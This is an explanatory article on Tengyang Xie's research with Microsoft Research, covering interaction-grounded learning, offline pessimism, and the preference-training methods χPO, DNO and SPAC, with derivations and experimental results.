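# Tengyang Xie's Work with Microsoft Research on Reinforcement Learning Theory and Language Model Alignment

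## Tengyang Xie, the Microsoft collaborators and the problem they shared

Tengyang Xie is a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trying to collect reward. Much of Xie's early work was theory about learning from limited data, especially data that somebody else collected. With colleagues at Microsoft Research and several universities, Xie later applied that theory to language models and developed three methods for training a model from judgments of which of two responses is better. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) introduced χPO (read "chi-PO"), which learns cautiously from a fixed dataset. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced DNO, which trains a model in rounds on a stronger model's judgments.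 *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduced XPO, which adds a bonus that pushes the model toward responses it would otherwise rarely produce.

### From Illinois to Microsoft to Wisconsin

Xie completed a PhD at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign under Nan Jiang, with the dissertation *Reinforcement learning with offline data* (July 2023). It begins by contrasting Go and StarCraft II, which reinforcement learning had mastered and where a program can play as many games as it needs, with robotics, driving and health care, where each trial costs money or puts someone at risk. Most of the dissertation therefore concerns learning from existing records alone. The last part connects this to online learning, where the learner gathers its own data.

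The link to Microsoft predates Xie's time there. Jiang was a postdoc at Microsoft Research's New York lab in 2017–2018, and Jiang's website lists a 2017 paper on exploration with Akshay Krishnamurthy and John Langford, both later co-authors of Xie. Xie's 2021 and 2022 papers with the New York lab still give an Illinois address. *CDIS Welcomes New Faculty Members*, from Wisconsin's computing school, places Xie's later postdoc, which followed the doctorate, at Microsoft Research's "New England and New York City Lab".

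The DNO paper of April 2024 lists Xie at Microsoft Research, and the XPO paper, dated May 30, 2024, gives a Wisconsin address. If the postdoc began right after the degree, it lasted a year or a little less, though addresses on papers show only roughly when people move. The UW–Madison Data Science Institute, on its page *Tengyang Xie*, now lists Xie as an assistant professor in the Department of Computer Sciences. General searches for Xie's name found only university profiles and technical papers, with no statements about AI risk or governance.

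Xie is the only person who worked on all three preference methods. Dylan Foster and Krishnamurthy co-wrote the χPO and XPO papers. Microsoft Research lists Foster as a principal researcher at its New England lab. Corby Rosset and Ahmed Awadallah co-wrote the DNO and XPO papers. The DNO paper gives their affiliation as Microsoft Research without naming a team, but the model they trained for it was Orca-2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Ching-An Cheng worked with Xie on DNO and, before that, on *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic*, a 2022 paper on learning from fixed data. The bibliography dblp also lists another theory paper, *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which Xie wrote with Foster, Jiang and others.

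Before the three methods, Langford and Paul Mineiro worked with Xie on a problem they named interaction-grounded learning, in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* by Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) and *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* by Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022). Neither Langford nor Mineiro co-wrote the paper for any of the three methods.

| Collaborator | Affiliation at the time | Joint papers with Xie |
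|---|---|---|
| Dylan Foster | Microsoft Research New England | Action-inclusive feedback (2022), density ratios (2024), XPO, χPO |
| Akshay Krishnamurthy | Microsoft | XPO, χPO |
| Ching-An Cheng | Microsoft Research | Actor-critic (2022), DNO |
| John Langford | Microsoft Research New York | Interaction-grounded learning (2021), action-inclusive feedback (2022) |
| Paul Mineiro | Microsoft Research New York | Interaction-grounded learning (2021), action-inclusive feedback (2022) |
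| Corby Rosset | Microsoft Research | DNO, XPO |
| Ahmed Awadallah | Microsoft Research | DNO, XPO |

### Learning from a reward that nobody reports

A smart speaker whose owner never rates it, but has a personal way of sounding pleased or annoyed, must simultaneously work out what the sounds mean and how to behave. In the 2021 setting, the learner sees a context *x* and picks one of *K* actions. The environment then produces a hidden reward *r*, either 0 or 1, and shows the learner only a feedback signal *y*. The learner must use many such rounds to find a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a decoder ψ that guesses the reward from the feedback.

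Simply maximizing the decoded reward fails, because a decoder that rates every signal as good would win. A decoder could also have the scale upside down. Xie and colleagues got around both problems by comparing the policy with one known to be bad, such as random guessing. Write V(π) for the true average reward of policy π, V(π, ψ) for its decoded reward, and Δψ for the decoder's average output when the hidden reward is 1 minus its average output when it is 0. Then

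$$V(\pi,\psi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi)=\big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta\psi .$$

The decoder that labels everything as good has Δψ = 0 and gains nothing. An upside-down decoder has a negative Δψ, so it scores well only with a policy worse than the bad one. With ten possible answers, random guessing, the bad policy, is right only a tenth of the time, so the upside-down solution can score at most 0.1, while a perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores 0.9. With two answers, both can reach 0.5, and random guessing no longer works as the bad policy.

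The equation depends on one strong assumption, conditional independence, which means that once the hidden reward is fixed, the feedback does not depend on the context or the action. For example, the owner's annoyed noise must be the same whatever the speaker did wrong. If this assumption holds and the bad policy is bad enough, the main theorem bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best available one, and the bound shrinks toward zero as data accumulate.

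In a small experiment, a learner had to name handwritten digits. Instead of a reward, it received a picture of a 1 if it was right and a 0 if it was wrong. After 60,000 examples, it reached 82.2% accuracy on average over 16 runs, against 85.6% for a learner that saw the true reward. Both figures varied by more than four points from run to run, so the gap is not large. The paper acknowledges that sorting the feedback pictures into two piles would also have solved this task, but proves that this method cannot work in general. In its counterexample, a right answer produces a picture of one particular digit and a wrong answer produces a picture of any of the other nine. If the learner guesses at random, all ten versions of this game, one for each digit that could mean "right", produce exactly the same mix of pictures.

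The independence assumption fails in brain–computer interfaces, one of the group's favorite applications. If a machine displays a number and reads a person's brain activity to learn whether the guess was right, the signal also depends on which number was displayed. In the 2022 paper, Xie and colleagues let the feedback depend on the action as well as the reward, and required only that it be independent of the context once both are fixed. Their method trains a reward predictor on the context and a decoder on the feedback. For each action, the two outputs should agree when the context and feedback occurred together and disagree when the pairs are shuffled. This recovers the hidden reward except for its sign. To determine the sign, the learner needs a baseline policy for each action whose chance of reward when taking that action is known to be clearly above or clearly below one half. Under these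 conditions, Xie and colleagues again proved that the method learns a near-optimal policy.

Training on preferences also requires inferring a reward that nobody observes, but an annotator says which response is better, so the sign of the reward is not ambiguous.

### Training a language model on preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model is the policy, the prompt is the context and the whole response is the action. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual three-stage procedure before replacing part of it. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers to get the reference model π_ref. They then sample pairs of responses from it, have people pick the better one in each pair, and fit a separate reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning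 to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. An AI can also judge the pairs, and Rosset and colleagues call both cases RLHF.

Getting from "this one is better" to a numerical reward takes an assumption. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every response has a reward *r* and that only the difference matters:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

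Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is one point higher has about a 73% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, a property used below. The model also rules out circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so DNO drops the assumption.

Since the reward model is only an estimate, a language model that chases its scores too hard will find responses that it overrates. The standard defense is KL regularization, a penalty on moving away from the reference model. Training then maximizes

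$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the log of the ratio between the new model's probability for a response and the reference model's, averaged over the new model's own responses. A large β keeps the new model close to the reference model it started from.

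Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from the fact that this objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities tilted toward reward. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, one of them worth a point more. With β = 1 the better response becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other; with β = 0.1, about 22,000 times. The formula is of little direct use, since Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to one, is a sum over every possible response. But it can also be solved for the reward:

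$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry compares two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss on a preference pair, with *y*₊ the preferred and *y*₋ the rejected response, that contains only probabilities a developer can compute:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right).$$

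The KL penalty now enters through the reference probabilities, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, and no longer has its own term.

Suppose that β = 0.1 and that training has made the preferred response twice as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected one half as likely. The margin inside σ is then 0.1 × (log 2 − log 0.5) = 0.139, which corresponds to a 53.5% chance that the preferred response wins, and the loss is about 0.626. Before training, both ratios were 1, the margin was zero and the loss was 0.693, so a fourfold shift in relative odds has reduced the loss only slightly. Raising the chance to 90% would require the relative odds to shift by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. Such a large shift is more plausible than it sounds, because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens (the word fragments it consists of),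 often hundreds of them. Still, a small β leaves the model a lot of room to drift from the reference model.

The loss also depends only on the relative size of the two ratios. Ratios of 0.4 and 0.1 give the same loss, 0.626, as ratios of 2 and 0.5, although a ratio of 0.4 means the preferred response has become less likely than it was at the start.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as the usual reinforcement learning stage at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue. General chat ability is often measured with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model answers 805 fixed instructions and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. The win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the model's answer. This judging favors long answers, and GPT-4 Turbo's own score ran from 22.9% when it was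 told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. To correct for this, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that separates the effect of length from those of the model and the instruction, then sets the length difference to zero to get the length-controlled win rate.

### Coverage

Nothing in the derivation of DPO guarantees that the preference pairs contain the responses that matter. Theorists call this the question of coverage, and Huang and colleagues measure it for a policy π by

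$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts, when the pairs come from the reference model. The reference model itself scores 1. A policy that always gives a response to which the reference model assigns a 1% chance scores 100, and the higher the number, the less the data reveal about how good that policy is.

The strength of a guarantee depends on which policy's coefficient it uses. Under "single-policy concentrability", the amount of data needed grows with the coefficient of the policy one hopes to match. Under the "all-policy" version, it grows with the largest coefficient of any policy the model could represent, so one badly covered policy is enough to make the guarantee useless, even if nobody would want to use that policy. For a language model, the largest coefficient is likely to be enormous.

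Even the single-policy version can't help when the good response is rare. If the reference model gives the best answer to a prompt once in a million tries, 60,000 pairs of samples for that prompt have only about an 11% chance of containing it.

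## Learning from a fixed set of preferences: pessimism and χPO

A developer with a fixed set of preference pairs has to decide how far to trust what they imply about responses that nobody compared. Too much trust causes overoptimization, in which the model keeps improving on its training objective while its true quality falls. DPO is also prone to this. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained with DPO and related methods commonly get better at first and then worse as their KL divergence from the reference model grows, according to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

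### How a model exploits gaps in the data

Huang and colleagues give an example with one prompt and four responses. The reference model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of preference pairs. One of these is worth 1 and the other 0, but the developer doesn't know which. The rest of the time, the model gives a fourth answer, worth 0.

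With 1,000 pairs, there is about a 13% chance that neither long shot appears in the data. Both possible reward functions then fit the pairs equally well, and training may pick the wrong one. If it does, DPO with β = 0.05 gives the worthless long shot about 96% of the time. The probability of the safe answer, which the data did contain, drops from 50% to about 4%, and the average true reward falls from 0.25 to about 0.02.

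No method could have found the good long shot from such data, but a method could have stuck to the safe answer. With the same mistaken reward function and the same β, χPO gives the safe answer more than 99% of the time. In this small example, DPO also usually gives the safe answer if β is larger, reaching about 94% at β ≈ 0.14. Huang and colleagues needed a more elaborate construction to prove that, in general, no β is good enough for DPO.

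χPO chooses a policy by a cautious estimate of its value, an approach called pessimism. Xie had worked on pessimism for several years before applying it to language models.

### Two earlier forms of caution

The earlier theory covers multi-step tasks, in which each action changes the situation, or state, the learner faces next. A value function predicts the total future reward of an action in a state. The Bellman equation requires this prediction to equal the immediate reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. When the data are limited, many value functions come close to satisfying the equation.

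Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep all of them. For each policy π, let F(π) be the set of value functions whose Bellman error on the data is below a threshold. The method takes the lowest value that any of these functions gives the policy at the starting state *s*₀, then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

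$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f\in F(\pi)} f(s_0,\pi).$$

The method therefore makes a cautious estimate of a whole policy's value from the starting state. Rival methods subtracted a penalty at every state and action, and these penalties can add up until the learner rejects good policies.

The main theorem compares the learned policy with any other policy. If the data cover that other policy, the learned one falls short of it by at most an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Where the data don't cover it, there is a further error that depends on how much the remaining value functions disagree. The guarantee requires only single-policy concentrability, meaning that the data cover the policy used for comparison. The theorem also assumes that the available functions can represent the value of every policy and that applying the Bellman equation to one of them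 gives another. The exact method takes too much computation to run on large problems, so the paper adds a version that needs less computation but has a weaker guarantee. *OPRIDE* (2026) bases a method for learning multi-step tasks from preferences on the same idea.

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) instead applies pessimism to the gain over the policy that collected the data. It sets up a game between an actor, which chooses a policy, and a critic, which looks for a value function that makes the actor's policy look as bad as possible compared with the data-collecting policy. A penalty on Bellman error keeps the critic's value function roughly consistent with the data. An actor that copies the data-collecting policy has a gain of zero whatever the critic does, so the best worst-case gain can't be negative.

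So, apart from statistical and optimization error, the learned policy is no worse than the original for a wide range of weights on the Bellman penalty. In the idealized case of unlimited data, this holds for every weight, including zero, where the method only imitates. This guarantee is useful in medicine, where trying out a badly tuned policy could hurt someone. With a well-chosen weight, the method also competes with any covered policy, though the error in that comparison shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size.

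The practical version did well on simulated walking and hopping robots. On one dataset for a two-legged walker, it scored 92.5, compared with 73.9 for the best competing method and 14.8 for the policy that generated the data. It failed on recordings of people controlling a simulated hand. In the pen-handling task, it scored 53.1, far below the demonstrators' 207.8, though no other method matched the demonstrators either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their policy class could not represent the demonstrators' behavior, which would violate an assumption of the theorem.

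### From KL to χ²

Searching through every plausible reward function is impractical for a language model, so Huang and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the model cautious without that search.

The KL penalty fails at this because it grows too slowly. Suppose the fitted reward has a typical error of *e* when it compares responses from the reference model. On responses from another policy π, the average error can reach about *e* times the square root of the coverage coefficient C^π. If π always gives a response that has a 1% chance under the reference model, the coefficient is 100 and the error can reach about 10*e*. If the chance is one in a million, the error can reach about 1,000*e*. The possible error is a hundred times larger in the second case, but the KL divergence only triples, from 4.6 to 13.8.

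The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is, up to a constant scaling and shift, the coverage coefficient itself. Used as a penalty, it turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A policy can now gain at most about e√C from errors in the reward, and the penalty subtracts βC. Its net gain therefore never exceeds e²/(4β), however badly the data cover the policy. The KL penalty gives no such limit, because it grows only logarithmically with C, more slowly than √C.

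To avoid training a separate reward model, Huang and colleagues then followed the derivation of DPO, which solves the penalized objective for the reward. This step needs a penalty that never drives a response's probability to exactly zero. The χ² penalty can do that, so they added the KL penalty back in. For the ratio *z* = π/π_ref, the combined penalty corresponds to the function ½(z − 1)² + z log z, whose derivative is

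$$\phi(z)=z+\log z .$$

The reward then equals βφ(z) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt and cancels within a preference pair, as in DPO. The loss on a pair, with *z*₊ and *z*₋ the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses, is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(z_+)-\beta\phi(z_-)\big]\Big).$$

Here *R* is the largest possible reward, and clipping keeps the margin between −2*R* and 2*R*. A pair whose margin was outside this range before clipping no longer contributes to the model's updates. Apart from the clipping, χPO changes one line of DPO's code, replacing log z with z + log z. The KL term is needed only for the derivation, and the theory gives the same guarantee when the term's weight is much smaller.

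DPO's loss is the same for ratios of 2 and 0.5 as for ratios of 0.4 and 0.1. With β = 0.1, χPO's loss is 0.559 for the first pair and 0.612 for the second, so it favors the model that has made the preferred response more likely.

The larger difference is how much each method raises the probability of a response with a high estimated reward. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reward exceeds the prompt's normalizing constant by 2. DPO's solution multiplies the reference probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million. χPO's multiplies it by about 17, the value of *z* that solves z + log z = 20. The constant differs between the methods, so these figures compare the two formulas and not two trained models. Even so, when rewards lie between 0 and *R*, χPO can raise a probability by a factor of at most roughly 1 + *R*/β, while DPO can raise it by up to roughly e^(*R*/β).

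### The guarantee

The main theorem assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference model and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and *R*. The set Π of policies that the language model can represent must contain the best policy under the combined penalty. For every policy in Π, the margins before clipping must stay below some bound *V*. Write J(π) for the true average reward of a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ that χPO learns from *n* pairs satisfies, for every comparison policy π′ and up to constant factors,

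$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,C^{\pi'}+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

The second term is the error from too much caution and grows with β. The third is the error from overoptimization and shrinks as β grows. At the best β for a given π′, only the first term matters, so halving the error takes four times as many pairs. The reference model has a coverage coefficient of 1, so with enough data χPO can't end up much worse than the model it started from. DPO's guarantees, by contrast, depend on the worst-covered policy in Π.

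### The summarization experiment

The February 2025 version of the paper includes what Huang and colleagues call preliminary evaluations. They trained Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model, to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. Each entry in the table is a win rate in percent with its standard error over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the data.

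| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The two methods are tied in the first row, which is the usual setup for DPO. χPO does better when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak, as the theory predicts. But χPO still loses eight points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05.

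The comparison also slightly favors χPO, because χPO adds the χ² term to the KL term and so has a stronger penalty at the same β. The experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive than DPO to a poorly chosen β or number of epochs, but not that a carefully tuned χPO outperforms a carefully tuned DPO.

### SPAC, a second method for the same task

In June 2024, shortly after the XPO paper, Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), including Xie, applied the actor–critic game to preference data in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*. In each round of their method, SPAC, the current model generates a response to every prompt. Training then lowers the probability of these responses relative to those in the dataset, while a second term, weighted by λ, fits the recorded preferences as DPO does. The method is pessimistic about the model's own responses because it makes their implied reward as low as the preferences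 allow. SPAC needs newly generated responses in every round but no new preference judgments.

SPAC also has a guarantee under single-policy concentrability. Ji and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B for three rounds on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had judged. The average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning rose from 60.10 to 64.47, compared with 61.95 for DPO. They used a single random seed, and the benchmarks don't directly measure whether people prefer the answers. The theory requires a λ that grows with the square root of the dataset's size, but to keep training stable, they changed the loss and used λ values as small as 1. Huang and colleagues, again including Xie, later listed SPAC among the methods that developers can't implement without departing from the theory or making unrealistic assumptions.

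### Limits of the guarantee

χPO's theorem has demanding conditions too. Nobody can check whether a given network can represent the target policy. The factor e^(2*R*) is about 7 for a reward range of 1 and about 22,000 for a range of 5, and the number of pairs needed grows with its square. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley-Terry model. When one response is much better than another, it wins nearly every comparison, and the pairs reveal little about the size of the gap.

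The best value of β depends on the coverage of the policy one hopes to match, which the developer doesn't know. A default proportional to 1/√*n* works for all policies at once, but the error bound then grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient instead of its square root, which makes it ten times larger for a coefficient of 100. Huang and colleagues prove that in one setting a single β is best for every comparison policy, but they don't know how to find it from data.

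The assumption about where the pairs come from is often false. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that the responses in UltraFeedback came from a pool of models that included GPT-4, whose response probabilities developers can't look up. Their alternative, PEPO, trains several DPO-like models on separate parts of the data and favors responses to which all of them assign high probability. It beat DPO on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. PEPO doesn't require knowing the data's source, but its proof covers only the tabular case, with finite lists of prompts and responses and no generalization between them.

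*SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to private and corrupted labels, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) offers χPO's combined penalty as an option. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies the χ² penalty when a model picks among sampled responses, and obtains a bound of the same form as χPO's.

### When KL regularization is enough

Several recent results look more favorable to KL regularization. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that it works under single-policy concentrability, and that the amount of data needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε² as in χPO's theorem. But the method also uses a pessimistic estimate of the reward, so the guarantee doesn't rest on KL regularization alone.

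*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that plain estimates achieve the same 1/ε rate without pessimism. However, according to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), results of this kind for the usual KL penalty either require coverage of all policies or include a factor that grows exponentially with 1/β.

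These papers also measure success by the reward minus the KL penalty, whereas χPO's theorem uses the reward alone. A policy far from the reference model scores poorly on the penalized measure even if its responses are excellent, so a method loses less by ignoring such a policy. The penalized measure is reasonable for a developer who wants the penalty for its own sake, for example to preserve a model's other abilities, but Huang and colleagues' criticism still applies when the penalty is used only to guard against errors in the reward.

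In practice the KL penalty does help. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which training against an ordinary reward model went much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty was unnecessary when the reward model had been made pessimistic.

### Preferences that go in circles

All of χPO's guarantees so far depend on the Bradley-Terry model. Without it there may be no best response, and the natural goal becomes a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues proved that data covering such a policy are not enough to learn one. They constructed two cases with different true preferences in which the reference model covers such a policy well, and showed that every learning method fails by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however many pairs it has. The data must also cover policies that might beat it. An iterative version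 of χPO can learn an unbeaten policy if, for every policy, the data cover some opposing policy that does nearly as well against it as the best opponent.

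## Training in rounds on a stronger model's judgments: Direct Nash Optimization

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) trains a model in rounds. In each round, the model answers a batch of prompts, a stronger model compares the answers, and the judgments become the data for the next round, so training isn't limited to a fixed dataset. DNO also drops the Bradley-Terry model, so in theory it can handle circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

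### Preferences that no reward can express

Suppose a judge always prefers response a to b, b to c, and c to a. Rewards for the three responses would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. Cycles can arise even when every individual is consistent. If one person ranks the responses a, b, c, another b, c, a, and a third c, a, b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

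Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the reward with a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its answer:

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

The goal is the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

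$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

When both players use this policy, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. It wins at least half the time against every other policy, counting a tie as half a win. In the cycle above, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time.

Munos and colleagues argue that this goal also suits a divided population better. In one example, there are three groups of nearly equal size whose combined preferences form a cycle. The policy with the highest reward always gives the same response and switches to another after a tiny change in the groups' sizes, while the equilibrium stays close to an even mix of responses.

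GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in the original DNO experiments, has some circular preferences. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had it compare the answers of three models at a time on AlpacaEval's prompts. Its choices were circular on about 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three models were similar in quality. The order in which it saw the answers explained part of this. After averaging over prompts and both orders, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models they compared. The Bradley-Terry model therefore doesn't describe a judge like this one exactly, but the error is probably not large.

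### From win rates to a training loss

In round *t*, DNO rewards a response by its chance of beating an answer from the current policy:

$$r_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

This reward changes whenever the policy does, so it can describe a cycle that no fixed reward could. The ideal next policy maximizes its win rate against the current one, minus η times its KL divergence from the current one. The solution has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, with the current policy in place of the reference model:

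$$\pi^*_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_t(x,y)/\eta}}{Z_t(x)}.$$

Theorists call this update soft policy iteration. Suppose the current policy gives a, b and c with probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and η = 1. Response a ties with itself, beats b and loses to c, so its win rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5. The win rates of b and c are 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying each probability by *e* to the power of its win rate and rescaling gives about (0.595, 0.162, 0.242). The new policy beats the old one 51.6% of the time.

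As in DPO, comparing two responses to the same prompt makes Z_t cancel. Let *w*(*y*) be the new policy's probability for response *y* divided by the current policy's. For responses *y*₁ and *y*₂, the training target and the model's prediction are

$$z=\sigma\big(r_t(x,y_1)-r_t(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \hat z=\sigma\left(\eta\log\frac{w(y_1)}{w(y_2)}\right),$$

and training minimizes the cross-entropy between them. In the example, the target for c against b is σ(0.7 − 0.3), or about 0.60. The update therefore favors c, even though b wins every direct comparison between the two, because c does better against a policy that mostly answers a.

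### What the theory guarantees

The current policy wins half the time against itself and pays no penalty, so it scores exactly ½ on the objective. The best policy can't score lower, which means that

$$P(\pi^*_{t+1}\succ\pi_t)\ \geq\ \tfrac12+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t)\big].$$

In the example, this guarantees a win rate of at least 50.8%.

However, a new policy can beat the previous one without getting closer to the equilibrium. An opponent that always answers c beats the old policy 70% of the time and the new one 71.6% of the time, so the update made the policy easier to exploit. The theory guarantees only that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the equilibrium, a result from earlier work on self-play by Gokul Swamy and colleagues. To use this average, a developer would have to keep every round's model and pick one at random for each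 answer, which Rosset and colleagues call unrealistic.

Other methods make the final policy itself converge. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, so their method reaches the equilibrium of the penalized game rather than the original one. Rosset and colleagues describe a version of DNO with this penalty in an appendix. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) periodically updates the reference model to reach the original equilibrium. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) converges quickly in the penalized game, but its algorithm is designed for the tabular case, without generalization between responses.

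The guarantee of improvement also assumes that training reaches the ideal policy. The main theorem of Rosset and colleagues bounds how far a round of training on *N* pairs can miss it. With probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi_{t+1},\pi^*_{t+1}\big)^2\Big]\ \lesssim\ \frac{C_t\,R_{\max}^2\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

Here D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. Halving the bound on this distance takes four times as many pairs. The theorem assumes that the language model can represent each round's ideal policy and that the logarithms of the probability ratios stay between −R_max and R_max.

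The coverage coefficient C_t compares the error on responses from the ideal and learned policies with the error on the responses used for training. With χPO, coverage depends on existing data, whereas a developer using DNO chooses the source of the training pairs. One round usually changes a model only moderately, so the model's current answers should resemble those of the ideal next policy, and training on them should keep C_t small.

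### The procedure in practice

The version of DNO that Rosset and colleagues ran has five steps in each round:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo writes a sixth.
2. GPT-4 Turbo sees all six answers together and scores each on a six-point scale. The first points are for being a relevant answer at all, and the last is for being entirely correct, concise and expert.
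3. Answers that score 5 or 6 can be the preferred half of a pair. The rejected answer must score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the preferred answer came from the model in training.
4. The developer adds some pairs from earlier rounds, at most 30% of those from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before it.
5. The model trains on the pairs with DPO's loss for at most one epoch. The reference model is the model as it stood at the start of the round.

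The next round uses new prompts. After the last round, the developer compares the models from all the rounds and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Including GPT-4 Turbo's answers adds responses that the model itself would rarely produce.

This is DPO in rounds with carefully selected pairs, and the theorem doesn't cover it. One difference is that the theorem's target for a pair can't exceed σ(1), about 0.73, because win rates lie between 0 and 1, while DPO's loss sets the target to 1. Rosset and colleagues justify using 1 by multiplying the win rates and η by the same constant, which leaves the ideal policy unchanged and brings the targets closer to 1. A larger constant also weakens the error bound, so they train only on pairs with a large gap in scores, for which a smaller constant is enough. But nobody has measured what gap in win rate corresponds to two points on the scale.

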